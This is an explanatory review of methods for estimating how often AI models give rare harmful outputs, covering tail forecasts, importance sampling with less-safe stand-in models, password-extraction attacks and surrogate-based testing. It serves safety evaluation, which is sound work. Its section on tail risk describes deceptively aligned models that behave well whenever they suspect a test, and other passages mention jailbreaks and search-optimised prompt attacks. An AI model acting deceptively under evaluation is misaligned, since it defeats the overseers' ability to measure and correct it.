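They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. In practice, people find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when it fails. Even an innocuous rewording can change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each, and estimated the elicitation probabilities by importance sampling, which makes rare answers more common and then reweights them to correct for this. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million attempts, but did so 19% of the time for one rewording of it.

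Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original query had rewordings in both groups. The predictions therefore worked for new wordings of familiar requests, in a set little more than twice the size of the sample used to make them, and provide little evidence about new kinds of request.

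### Why the line runs too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the error of the line mathematically. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

forecast − actual score = rank term + curvature term − missed-mode term,

plus a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail.

The *rank term* comes from treating the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 score. Its true rarity varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The discrepancy is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, which is treated as one in 100 but averages about one in 105. Plotting the highest score as less rare than it typically is makes the line too steep, so the forecast is usually too high.

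In the earlier example, where the score rose by 0.5 for every tenfold increase, a forecast for 100 times as many queries would be too high by about 0.33 on average, roughly the difference between predicting 19% and 10%. The bias grows with the length of the forecast. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts for choosing between attack models tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer forecasts.

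The abstract of an earlier version of the analysis, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls this the safety-favorable direction. But Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the forecast and the model's tail. An evaluator can remove the average bias by assigning slightly different rarities to the ten scores, then add a deliberate margin. The random part of the rank term remains even if the tail is perfectly straight.

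The *curvature term* depends on the model. The line overestimates scores that rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, as they do in a normal distribution, and underestimates scores that rise faster and faster. Larger tests reduce this error for tails of the Gumbel type, because these tails straighten further out, but a test of a few hundred queries may not reach that far.

### A kind of failure that the test never meets

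The *missed-mode term* always lowers the forecast. The missed mode is a rare, much more dangerous kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test, so the ten highest test scores come only from ordinary queries. In Anthropic's comparison, the lake would have a layer of much colder water just below the deepest measurement.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a small example in which the test usually contains no dangerous layouts but the agent later meets some in use. The agent has to cross a grid of 64 squares to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. The chance that a test of 100 layouts includes none with traps is 0.9985¹⁰⁰, or 0.86. The chance that at least one of 2,000 layouts met in use has traps is 1 − 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.95. So in about 82% of cases, the evaluator forecasts from a test without traps and the agent later meets a layout that has them. Their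 experiment used 96 layouts for the test and 1,920 for use, which gives almost the same figures.

The same calculation applies to any rare mode. The next table is for a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of one million.

| Frequency of the dangerous kind of query | Chance that the test misses it and deployment contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
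| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% |

With a billion uses, modes as rare as one in a billion would also be likely to appear. Extending the line is easy, but each tenfold extension of the forecast brings in rarer kinds of query that the test provides no information about.

Enlarging the test until it contains one dangerous query doesn't make the forecast reliable. One very high score among nine ordinary ones changes the line a great deal, so the forecast depends on how many dangerous queries the test happened to include. The line describes dangerous queries reliably only when all ten scores come from them. In the grid example, a test would need about 6,700 layouts to contain ten with traps on average, more than three times as many as the deployment contains.

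Schwarzer and Niekum's other main example is a password game. A language model's instructions contain a secret password it must never reveal, and the queries try to extract it. About 0.3% of the queries are attacks that a computer search has optimised against the model. A test of 44 queries usually contains none of them, and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. For the original model, the forecast of the highest probability of revealing the password was typically off by about 1.75 orders of magnitude (root mean square error), a factor of more than 50.

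Schwarzer and Niekum designed both examples to make the forecast fail. Jones and colleagues' queries may have been unusually favourable to the forecast, because one model wrote all the queries for each question from the same instructions.

Real conversations give mixed results. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and a chatbot. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

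Forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000 tended to be too high for other properties of WildChat conversations, such as toxicity and reply length. These measures seem to have an upper limit, which the line doesn't account for. For another measure, how improbable a whole reply was under a small language model, the forecast was too low on average. So both the shape of the tail and the usual direction of the error differed between measures from the same collection. An evaluator can't assume that a method that errs on the side of caution for one kind of failure will do so for another.

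### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. At each step of training, they randomly split a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", fit the line to the test, and measure how badly it predicts the highest deployment scores. They then adjust the model to reduce this error.

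A model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and always split the queries the same way, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score.

In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't seen in training, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. Either training the model to reveal the password less often or correcting the forecast afterwards reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the grid example, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to do its task well. Also correcting the forecasts afterwards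 raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for task training.

The gains on real conversations were smaller. A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. In earlier attempts on these prompts, both the main method and ordinary safety training had ruined the models' replies.

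The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. Their risk scores for language models covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower its score by revealing the password later in the reply. They checked for this in a model with 4 billion parameters by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained one in none.

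The remedy also needs a training set large enough to contain the rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models on new passwords and layouts, but only on kinds of attack and trap that had appeared in training. A developer who hasn't encountered a dangerous kind of query can't include it, so the training offers no assurance about the kinds most likely to be missing from the test as well. The remedy is more useful to a developer who has already run one very large test and wants reliable forecasts from small ones afterwards.

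Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people send. A kind of query too rare to appear in the test may still turn up early in a large deployment. If such queries make the model fail 1% of the time, the first one will most likely get a harmless answer. A developer who measures elicitation probabilities would still see that this query's probability is high, and might be able to fix the problem before it causes harm.

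## Can a less safe version of a model reveal how often the safe one fails?

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability of each test query, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. If a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 10,000 answers still has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful one. But developers usually have less safe versions of the same model, for example from before its safety training, which may answer the same query harmfully much of the time. An evaluator can use such a version as a *stand-in* and use its failures to estimate how often the *target*, the model under test, fails.

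### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator samples responses from the stand-in and gives each harmful one a weight that corrects for how much more often the stand-in produces it. Write p(x) for the probability that the target gives response x, and q(x) for the same probability in the stand-in. With k responses from the stand-in, the estimated failure rate of the target is

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

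where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The evaluator can calculate the weight p/q exactly if both models' token probabilities are available, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a query has only three possible responses.

| Response | Probability in the target | Probability in the stand-in | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
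| Refusal | 99.99% | 80% | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

A sample of 500 responses from the stand-in will contain about 50 of each harmful answer. The estimate is then (50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002)/500, or one in 10,000, which is the target's true rate. The standard error is about 11% of the estimate. An evaluator who sampled 500 responses from the target instead would have a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one, and would need about 860,000 responses to match the stand-in's precision.

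The estimate is right on average because q cancels out. The stand-in produces x with probability q(x), and the weight divides by q(x), which leaves h(x)p(x). The cancellation fails if q(x) is zero, because the evaluator never sees x. If the stand-in never gave answer B, the estimate would settle at 0.008% instead of 0.01%, however many responses the evaluator sampled. Importance sampling is therefore unbiased only if the stand-in can produce every failure the target can.

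In practice, the stand-in also has to produce those failures often enough. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates a theorem about how many samples this takes. Applied to a stand-in, it gives a critical number of roughly

e^D / (the stand-in's failure rate),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's mix of failures and the stand-in's. D is zero if both models produce the various failures in the same proportions, and grows as the proportions differ. In the example, D is about 0.19, so the critical number is only six. Real responses are much longer, and small differences at each token add up. An average divergence of 0.02 per token comes to 10 over 500 tokens, which multiplies the number of samples by about 22,000. A good stand-in therefore fails often and fails in much the same way as the target.

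### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first measured directly how often five small open models gave harmful answers to 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each query, they compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

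| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated attempts can also change which model looks safer. With few attempts, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer queries harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 attempts it answered more of them harmfully.

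Mistakes by the judge could explain some of these results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries even for a perfectly safe model. Its real error rate was probably lower, because at that rate Olmo-3-7B would almost certainly have scored higher than 17.9%. If the judge was equally accurate for every model, its errors can explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

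To estimate the rates with less computation, Angell and colleagues altered each target's internal activity to make a stand-in that refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but moves the stand-in further from the target, which makes the weights more erratic. They therefore tuned the strength of the alteration on a tenth of the queries. They also tried blending the stand-in's token probabilities with the target's, and having the stand-in write only the opening of a response before the target finished it.

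The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. The reduction in samples is far smaller than in the three-response example, as expected with long responses and an imperfect match.

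The method's accuracy for the rarest failures remains unknown. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per query, so one harmful answer is consistent with a true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out every query for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, and evaluators need a surrogate most for these queries. For Olmo-3-7B, they would be about 82% of the total.

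The estimates depended heavily on wording. One example is the query about xenophobic attitudes that took Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of that query raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate from about one in 8 million to 28%. Rewording a query about making somebody feel inferior because of their gender raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimate from zero to 14%. When sampled directly, the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. Even an accurate estimate near zero for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

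Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges with models that do not write out their reasoning. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

### Following a path between two models

Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri proposed another method in 2026, *logit path extrapolation*, which uses models partway between the target and the stand-in. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Their method mixes the scores of the two models:

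mixed logits = α × (target's logits) + (1 − α) × (stand-in's logits).

The mixture is the stand-in at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The evaluator measures how often it complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is still common. Pernice and Aranguri found that, once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. The evaluator therefore fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to α = 1 to estimate the target's compliance rate.

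Suppose the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6. Each step of 0.1 then divides the rate by ten, so extending the line to the target predicts a rate of one in a million. If the evaluator had run the mixture 100 times at each setting, these rates would come from ten compliant answers at α = 0.5 and one at α = 0.6. If there had been two compliant answers at α = 0.6 instead of one, the forecast would have been 32 times higher. Fitting the line to more than two points makes it steadier, but a long extrapolation still magnifies small errors.

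Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B. Their stand-in was a version of the model that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. They took standard harmful prompts that the target never complied with in 100 runs, and split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 runs and those it never did. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. It also did better than importance sampling, although they ran importance sampling without the stand-in tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

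Their score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Like a rank correlation, it can be high even when every estimate is too low. An evaluator could use the ranking to decide which prompts need more testing, but the reported savings don't apply to measuring the failure rate.

Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold in other settings. As with a polynomial fitted to an insurer's liabilities, the fitted data can't show whether the trend bends outside their range.

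### When the two versions fail in different ways

A commenter on their work gave a reason why it might bend. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The target calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million. The stand-in often says "numbskull" but hardly ever says "buffoon". An evaluator who tracks only "numbskull" along the path will miss most of the target's insults.

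Suppose the stand-in outputs "numbskull" in half of its replies and "buffoon" in one in 100 million, and that each insult is a single token. The mixing formula then gives these rates.

| α | "Numbskull" per million replies | "Buffoon" per million replies | Either insult per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stand-in) | 500,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |
| 0.2 | 59,000 | 0.07 | 59,000 |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 4,000 |
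| 0.6 | 250 | 0.8 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 1 (target) | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With 100 runs per setting, the evaluator will rarely see any insults once α exceeds about 0.35. A line fitted up to that point predicts about two insults per million replies from the target, but the true rate is 11. Until α reaches about 0.8, the total insult rate falls almost exactly as it would if the target never said "buffoon". Even at 0.8, the evaluator would need several million runs to detect the difference.

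Importance sampling has the same problem here. With 1,000 replies from the stand-in, the estimate will almost always be about one in a million. But there is a one-in-100,000 chance that the sample includes a "buffoon", whose weight of 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average 11 in a million, which is the true rate. The method is therefore unbiased, but almost every evaluator who used it would get an estimate 11 times too low.

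The error could be far larger than in this example, and only direct tests of the target can put an upper limit on it. Even if the target had passed all of 10,000 direct tests, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, 300 times the stand-in's estimate of one in a million.

Blending the stand-in with the target, as Angell and colleagues do, ensures that the stand-in can produce every response the target can, but those responses may still not appear in a sample. If the evaluator drew a tenth of all responses directly from the target, no weight could exceed ten, so the absurd estimate of 100% would disappear. But a "buffoon" would appear only about once in a million responses, and a sample of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of containing one.

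The commenter suggested capping how much more likely the stand-in can make any response than the target does. If the cap is a factor of C, the target's failure rate must be at least the stand-in's rate divided by C. This could prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because it sets no upper limit on the failures that the stand-in misses.

### An error that the error bars hide

Engineers who simulate rare failures in physical systems face the same difficulty. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a system that fails if a normally distributed quantity is very high or very low, and an analyst who samples only around the more likely of these two failures.

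Suppose failure begins 4 standard deviations above the average and 4.1 below it. The true failure probability is 5.2 in 100,000. An analyst who centres 10,000 samples on the upper threshold will get an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, which is 40% too low, with a standard error of 2%. The chance that any of those samples lands in the lower failure region is about three in a trillion. Drawing more samples would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate. If both thresholds were twice as far out, the estimate would be only 16% too low, because the more likely kind of failure would account for a larger share of the total. Missing a second kind of failure therefore isn't always serious, but the analyst can't tell from the samples how serious it is.

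*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that "dangerous underestimation" of the failure probability can go undetected when the system's structure is unknown, as with AI-driven vehicles. Its method trains a neural network to learn which conditions cause failure, then uses the result to estimate bounds on the failure probability instead of a single figure. The numerical tests include driving software. A language model's possible responses would be much harder to map than the conditions in a driving simulation.

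Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. They also note that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to build and tune its stand-in, and finding those can itself be a rare-event problem. Their own method starts without examples and gradually adjusts a copy of the target to make the failure more common, limiting the adjustment when the weights become too uneven.

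They tested it on more than 300 artificial events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events of one type, between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the stand-in. After training, 128 samples from GPT-2 Small were enough to bring 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million to within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. This is good evidence that importance sampling can estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000. But both models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers could specify each event exactly. Yang and colleagues also warn that training can concentrate the stand-in on a few failures that are easy to find. Their safeguard checks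 the weights of the samples drawn so far, and the weights in the two-threshold example would pass that check.

A search may also find nothing when failures are very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs it tested. Another method, which tended to overestimate, did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, so the best method depends partly on whether an evaluator would rather overestimate or underestimate.

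### Sampling only from the target

An evaluator can avoid using a stand-in by sampling more heavily from responses that seem to be going wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics to do this. The target model starts many responses at once, and the evaluator pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. The evaluator then copies responses in the small groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from the large groups that seem less likely to, and adjusts the responses' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

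Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 1%, and two of them look dangerous. The evaluator replaces these two with 50 copies weighing 0.04% each, and reduces the other 98 to 50 weighing 1.96% each. The target then continues all 100 separately. If five of the dangerous copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%.

This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the responses, because every token comes from the target. The evaluator can also change the definition of failure later and reuse the responses, whereas a stand-in built for the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure. But the method needs a warning sign partway through a response, which Liu, Didier and colleagues take from the model's internal representations. If a dangerous response looks ordinary until its last few words, the evaluator won't make extra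 copies of it and will probably miss it.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

All of these methods have to produce some failures, from either the target or a stand-in. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this may be impossible for the most serious failures. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, while users may try others or search harder. A model might also be *deceptively aligned*, meaning it pursues harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would presumably mistake a test for real use occasionally, but perhaps too rarely for any tester to see.

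The organisation, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, therefore wants to calculate the probability of failure from the structure of the network. In its example, a model's action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If each respect corresponds to a feature that is active on 1% of inputs, and the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. No tester would ever see that happen, but the calculation needs only the 20 separate rates, which are easy to measure.

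The estimated probability depends almost entirely on whether the features are independent. If all 20 always occurred together, it would be 1%. If they formed ten independent pairs, with the two features in each pair always occurring together, it would be one in 10²⁰. A deceptive model that decided to cause harm might well activate all 20 at once, so the research has to find descriptions of a network in which the features are approximately independent. The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate would still be enough to expose such a model, because a harmless one would almost never take a complex catastrophic action by accident. The approach also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic action, which the organisation says it doesn't yet know how to build.

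Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test at the same organisation, described in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, with methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. Both approaches outperformed direct sampling, and importance sampling performed best.

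Wu and Hilton also use SHA-256, a function that scrambles data in a way nobody knows how to reverse, to explain why searching for inputs can't always work. Suppose a model fails only if the scrambled version of its input begins with a particular string of 100 bits. Nobody could find such an input by searching, but anyone who understood the mechanism could estimate the probability of failure at about one in 2¹⁰⁰. That estimate applies only to randomly chosen inputs, so it would be little reassurance if somebody already knew an input that triggers the failure.

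The organisation has since turned to simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that analyses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported a first success in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are simple neural networks, and these had random weights, as a network does before training. The algorithm starts with the distribution of possible inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

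The gains were larger for rare events. An evaluator with a million samples can't measure probabilities far below one in a million. With about the same computation, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than that. The technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that further work could make training much more efficient where rare events cause most of the loss.

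The algorithm relies on the weights being random. It assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and corrects for the simplest departures from this. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the researchers don't yet know how to identify which ones to track. They expect this step to be much harder than the first. Without it, the method can't estimate the failure rate of any model that people use.

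## Can a few expensive runs correct a surrogate?

An evaluator with a few hundred expensive runs can use the surrogate only to pick the cases that look worst, then rely on the full evaluation's results for those cases. The evaluator can also keep the surrogate's estimates and use the expensive runs to measure their average error. Both approaches can work well when the surrogate's errors are common or occur in cases it already rates as risky. They help much less with a missed mode, meaning a rare group of failures that the surrogate rates as safe.

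### Letting the surrogate choose the scenarios

*Dynamic importance allocated nested simulation for variable annuity risk measurement* (Dang, Feng and Hardy, 2022) uses a surrogate only to rank scenarios. Its examples are 20-year policies in which a customer invests $1,000 in a fund and the insurer guarantees a minimum payout. The insurer trades shares and bonds every month to offset its risk. The goal is to estimate the insurer's expected shortfall, which is its average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. With 5,000 outer scenarios, only the 250 largest losses count towards that average, so most inner simulations in the other 4,750 scenarios are wasted.

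In the full model, markets switch between two states with different volatility, and customers cancel less often when their guarantee is valuable. The surrogate ignores both features and prices the guarantee with the Black–Scholes formula for put options, which takes almost no computation. For each month of the policy, the method has a budget of a million inner simulations, which it divides unequally among the scenarios. An equal split would give each scenario 200.

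1. Run the surrogate in all 5,000 scenarios and rank them by predicted loss.
2. Take the worst 400, which allows a margin of 150 over the 250 needed, and run 1,000 inner simulations in each.
3. Within this set, find the scenario that the surrogate ranks 150th from the bottom. From the simulated losses, estimate how high the full model might rank it, using a 95% upper limit.
4. If that scenario could be among the worst 250, others just outside the set could be too. Enlarge the set and repeat the comparison.
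5. When the set passes, divide the remaining inner simulations equally among its scenarios, and average the 250 largest losses that the full model gives.
6. If the set grows beyond a limit chosen in advance, stop, because the surrogate ranks the scenarios too poorly.

Dang and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times for two policies. One guaranteed the customer's money back after 20 years. The other also renewed the guarantee after ten years, which made the losses harder to estimate.

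| Scenarios that received inner simulations | Error, simple guarantee | Error, renewed guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.67% | 1.20% |
| The surrogate's worst 250 | 4.00% | 5.67% |
| The surrogate's worst 500 | 0.12% | 0.41% |
| The surrogate's worst 750 | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| As many as the method chose (about 654 and 826) | 0.12% | 0.21% |

These root mean square errors leave out the uncertainty from having only 5,000 outer scenarios. With the same amount of computation, the method's error was about a sixth of the error from equal division. A fixed set of 750 did slightly better for the renewed guarantee, but an insurer would not know the best size in advance.

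The surrogate's predicted losses were too far from the true ones to use directly. Only 78% of its worst 250 scenarios for the simple guarantee, and 57% for the renewed one, were among the true worst 250. Relying on its ranking without a margin of extra scenarios made the expected shortfall too low and was worse than not using the surrogate at all. A moderate margin was enough, because all the true worst 250 were among the surrogate's worst 557 scenarios for the simple guarantee and its worst 787 for the renewed one.

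### When the warning signal fails

Dang and colleagues also tested the method in markets with long periods of poor returns and high volatility. In all 20 repetitions, the set grew past a limit of 1,000 scenarios, which would have stopped the calculation. The surrogate's assumption that customers cancel at a constant rate caused this, and a small change to it fixed the ranking. An insurer that calculated its capital from the surrogate alone would not have been warned of the problem.

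The signal is not completely reliable. In another example, the set stopped growing at just under 600 even though the surrogate ranked some of the worst scenarios badly. The only signs of trouble were a scatter plot and a rank correlation of 0.56 within the set, slightly below the 0.6 that Dang and colleagues consider adequate. They say this can happen when a payout has two triggers and the surrogate includes only one.

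All these checks use scenarios that the surrogate ranked near the top, so the full model never runs on a terrible scenario that the surrogate ranked near the bottom. The insurer could test a random sample of the remaining scenarios, but a small sample may miss the problem. Suppose 20 of the true worst 250 scenarios were among the 4,346 outside a set of 654. A random sample of 200 from those 4,346 would have about a 61% chance of including at least one of the 20.

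### Rerunning the cases near the boundary

An evaluator who only needs to count failures can run the original model less often, because the size of each loss doesn't matter. Under Li and Xiu's rule, the evaluator uses the surrogate's prediction when it is far from the failure threshold and runs the original model when it is close.

Suppose losses are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, failure means exceeding the one-in-10,000 loss of 372, and the surrogate is never wrong by more than 10. The surrogate can misclassify a scenario only if it predicts a loss between 362 and 382. About 80 in a million scenarios fall in that range, and running the full evaluation on each of them would make the failure count exact.

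The assumption about the largest error is the weak point. If the surrogate omits a rare event that adds 1,000 to the loss, most of the affected scenarios will have ordinary predicted losses, far from the threshold, and the rule will accept the surrogate's prediction that they are safe.

### Searching for failures in trained agents

Software testers have used surrogates in a similar way to find failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO trains a small neural network on records from the agent's training to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent will fail. For an agent that parks a car, the conditions are 24 numbers that describe the car's position and heading, the target space and the spaces already taken. A search program repeatedly alters these numbers to raise the predicted chance of failure, and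 the testers then run the agent in the cases where that chance is highest.

A search for the highest predicted chance of failure can keep finding the same failure. To avoid this, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella's *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also rewards the search for trying conditions unlike those it has already selected. It groups failures by what the agent did, so that near-identical crashes count once. This search found up to 83% more distinct failures than INDAGO for a self-driving car and up to 40% more for the parking agent. It also cut the time to find a failure by up to 67%.

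The search confirms every failure by running the real agent, so an error in the surrogate wastes runs but can't produce a false result. But the search starts from conditions in which the agent failed during training, so it tends to find kinds of failure that the developer has already seen. It also doesn't measure how often failures occur, because it looks for them deliberately and nobody knows how likely it was to select each case.

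### Active testing

An evaluator can favour suspicious cases and still estimate a failure rate by selecting cases at random with known probabilities. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate to set these probabilities. The larger the loss the surrogate predicts for a case, the more likely that case is to be selected for labelling. The evaluator can update the surrogate with each new label before selecting the next case.

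The sample then contains too many suspicious cases, so Kossen and colleagues reweight the results, as in importance sampling. If there are N cases and a case has probability q of selection in each draw, its weight is

1/(Nq).

Their full formula is longer because they never select the same case twice.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The surrogate flags 100 responses, 45 of which are harmful. The evaluator has a budget of 100 expert checks and uses 50 on the flagged responses and 50 on the other 900.

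| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 900 |
| Harmful responses | 45 | 5 |
| Expert checks | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses found, on average | 22.5 | 0.28 |
| Weight of each | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The estimate averages (22.5 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 1.8)/100, or 5%, which is correct. Its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 checks chosen entirely at random. An evaluator who chose at random would need about three times as many checks for the same precision.

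Much of the remaining error comes from the harmful responses that the surrogate missed. About three-quarters of such tests would find none of them and give an estimate of around 4.5% on average. The rest would find at least one, and each one found would add 1.8 percentage points to the estimate. If misses are rarer, the weights become more extreme and the estimate depends more on luck. As with any importance sampling, every case must also have some chance of being selected.

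In the later *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues still use labels to improve the surrogate, but they estimate the result from its predictions for all the cases. When they evaluated image classifiers, this was more accurate than active testing with the same number of labels. But the accuracy depends on how good the surrogate is, and no weights remove its bias. For a safety test, active testing's guarantee seems worth the extra labels.

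### Measuring the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* keeps the surrogate's predictions and adds a measured correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with N cases that have only a prediction, f(x), and n cases that also have a true result, y. They estimate the average true result as

(1/N) Σ f(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x)).

The first sum is over the N unlabelled cases and the second over the n labelled ones. So the estimate is the surrogate's average plus its average error on the expensive cases. Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name of the difference estimator. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

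1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_error is the variance of the surrogate's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its predictions.

The correction works however bad the surrogate is, because a bad surrogate only widens the interval. In its basic form, it requires that both groups of cases are random samples from the same population and that the surrogate was not fitted to the labelled cases. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, only one method predicted benchmark scores better than a plain average, and a similar correction helped it.

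Suppose an AI judge reads 100,000 responses from a model and calls 8% of them harmful. The judge and a group of experts then both label another 1,000 responses. The judge flags 80 as harmful and the experts flag 60, because the judge has wrongly flagged 30 and missed 10. The judge therefore overestimates the harmful share by 2 percentage points on average, and the corrected estimate is 6%. Its 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the experts' labels alone. Adding the judge's 100,000 verdicts narrows the interval about as much as 400 more expert labels would.

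The evaluator can make the estimate more precise by giving the judge less weight. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by about 0.6 in both sums keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it as precise as one from about 1,950 expert labels.

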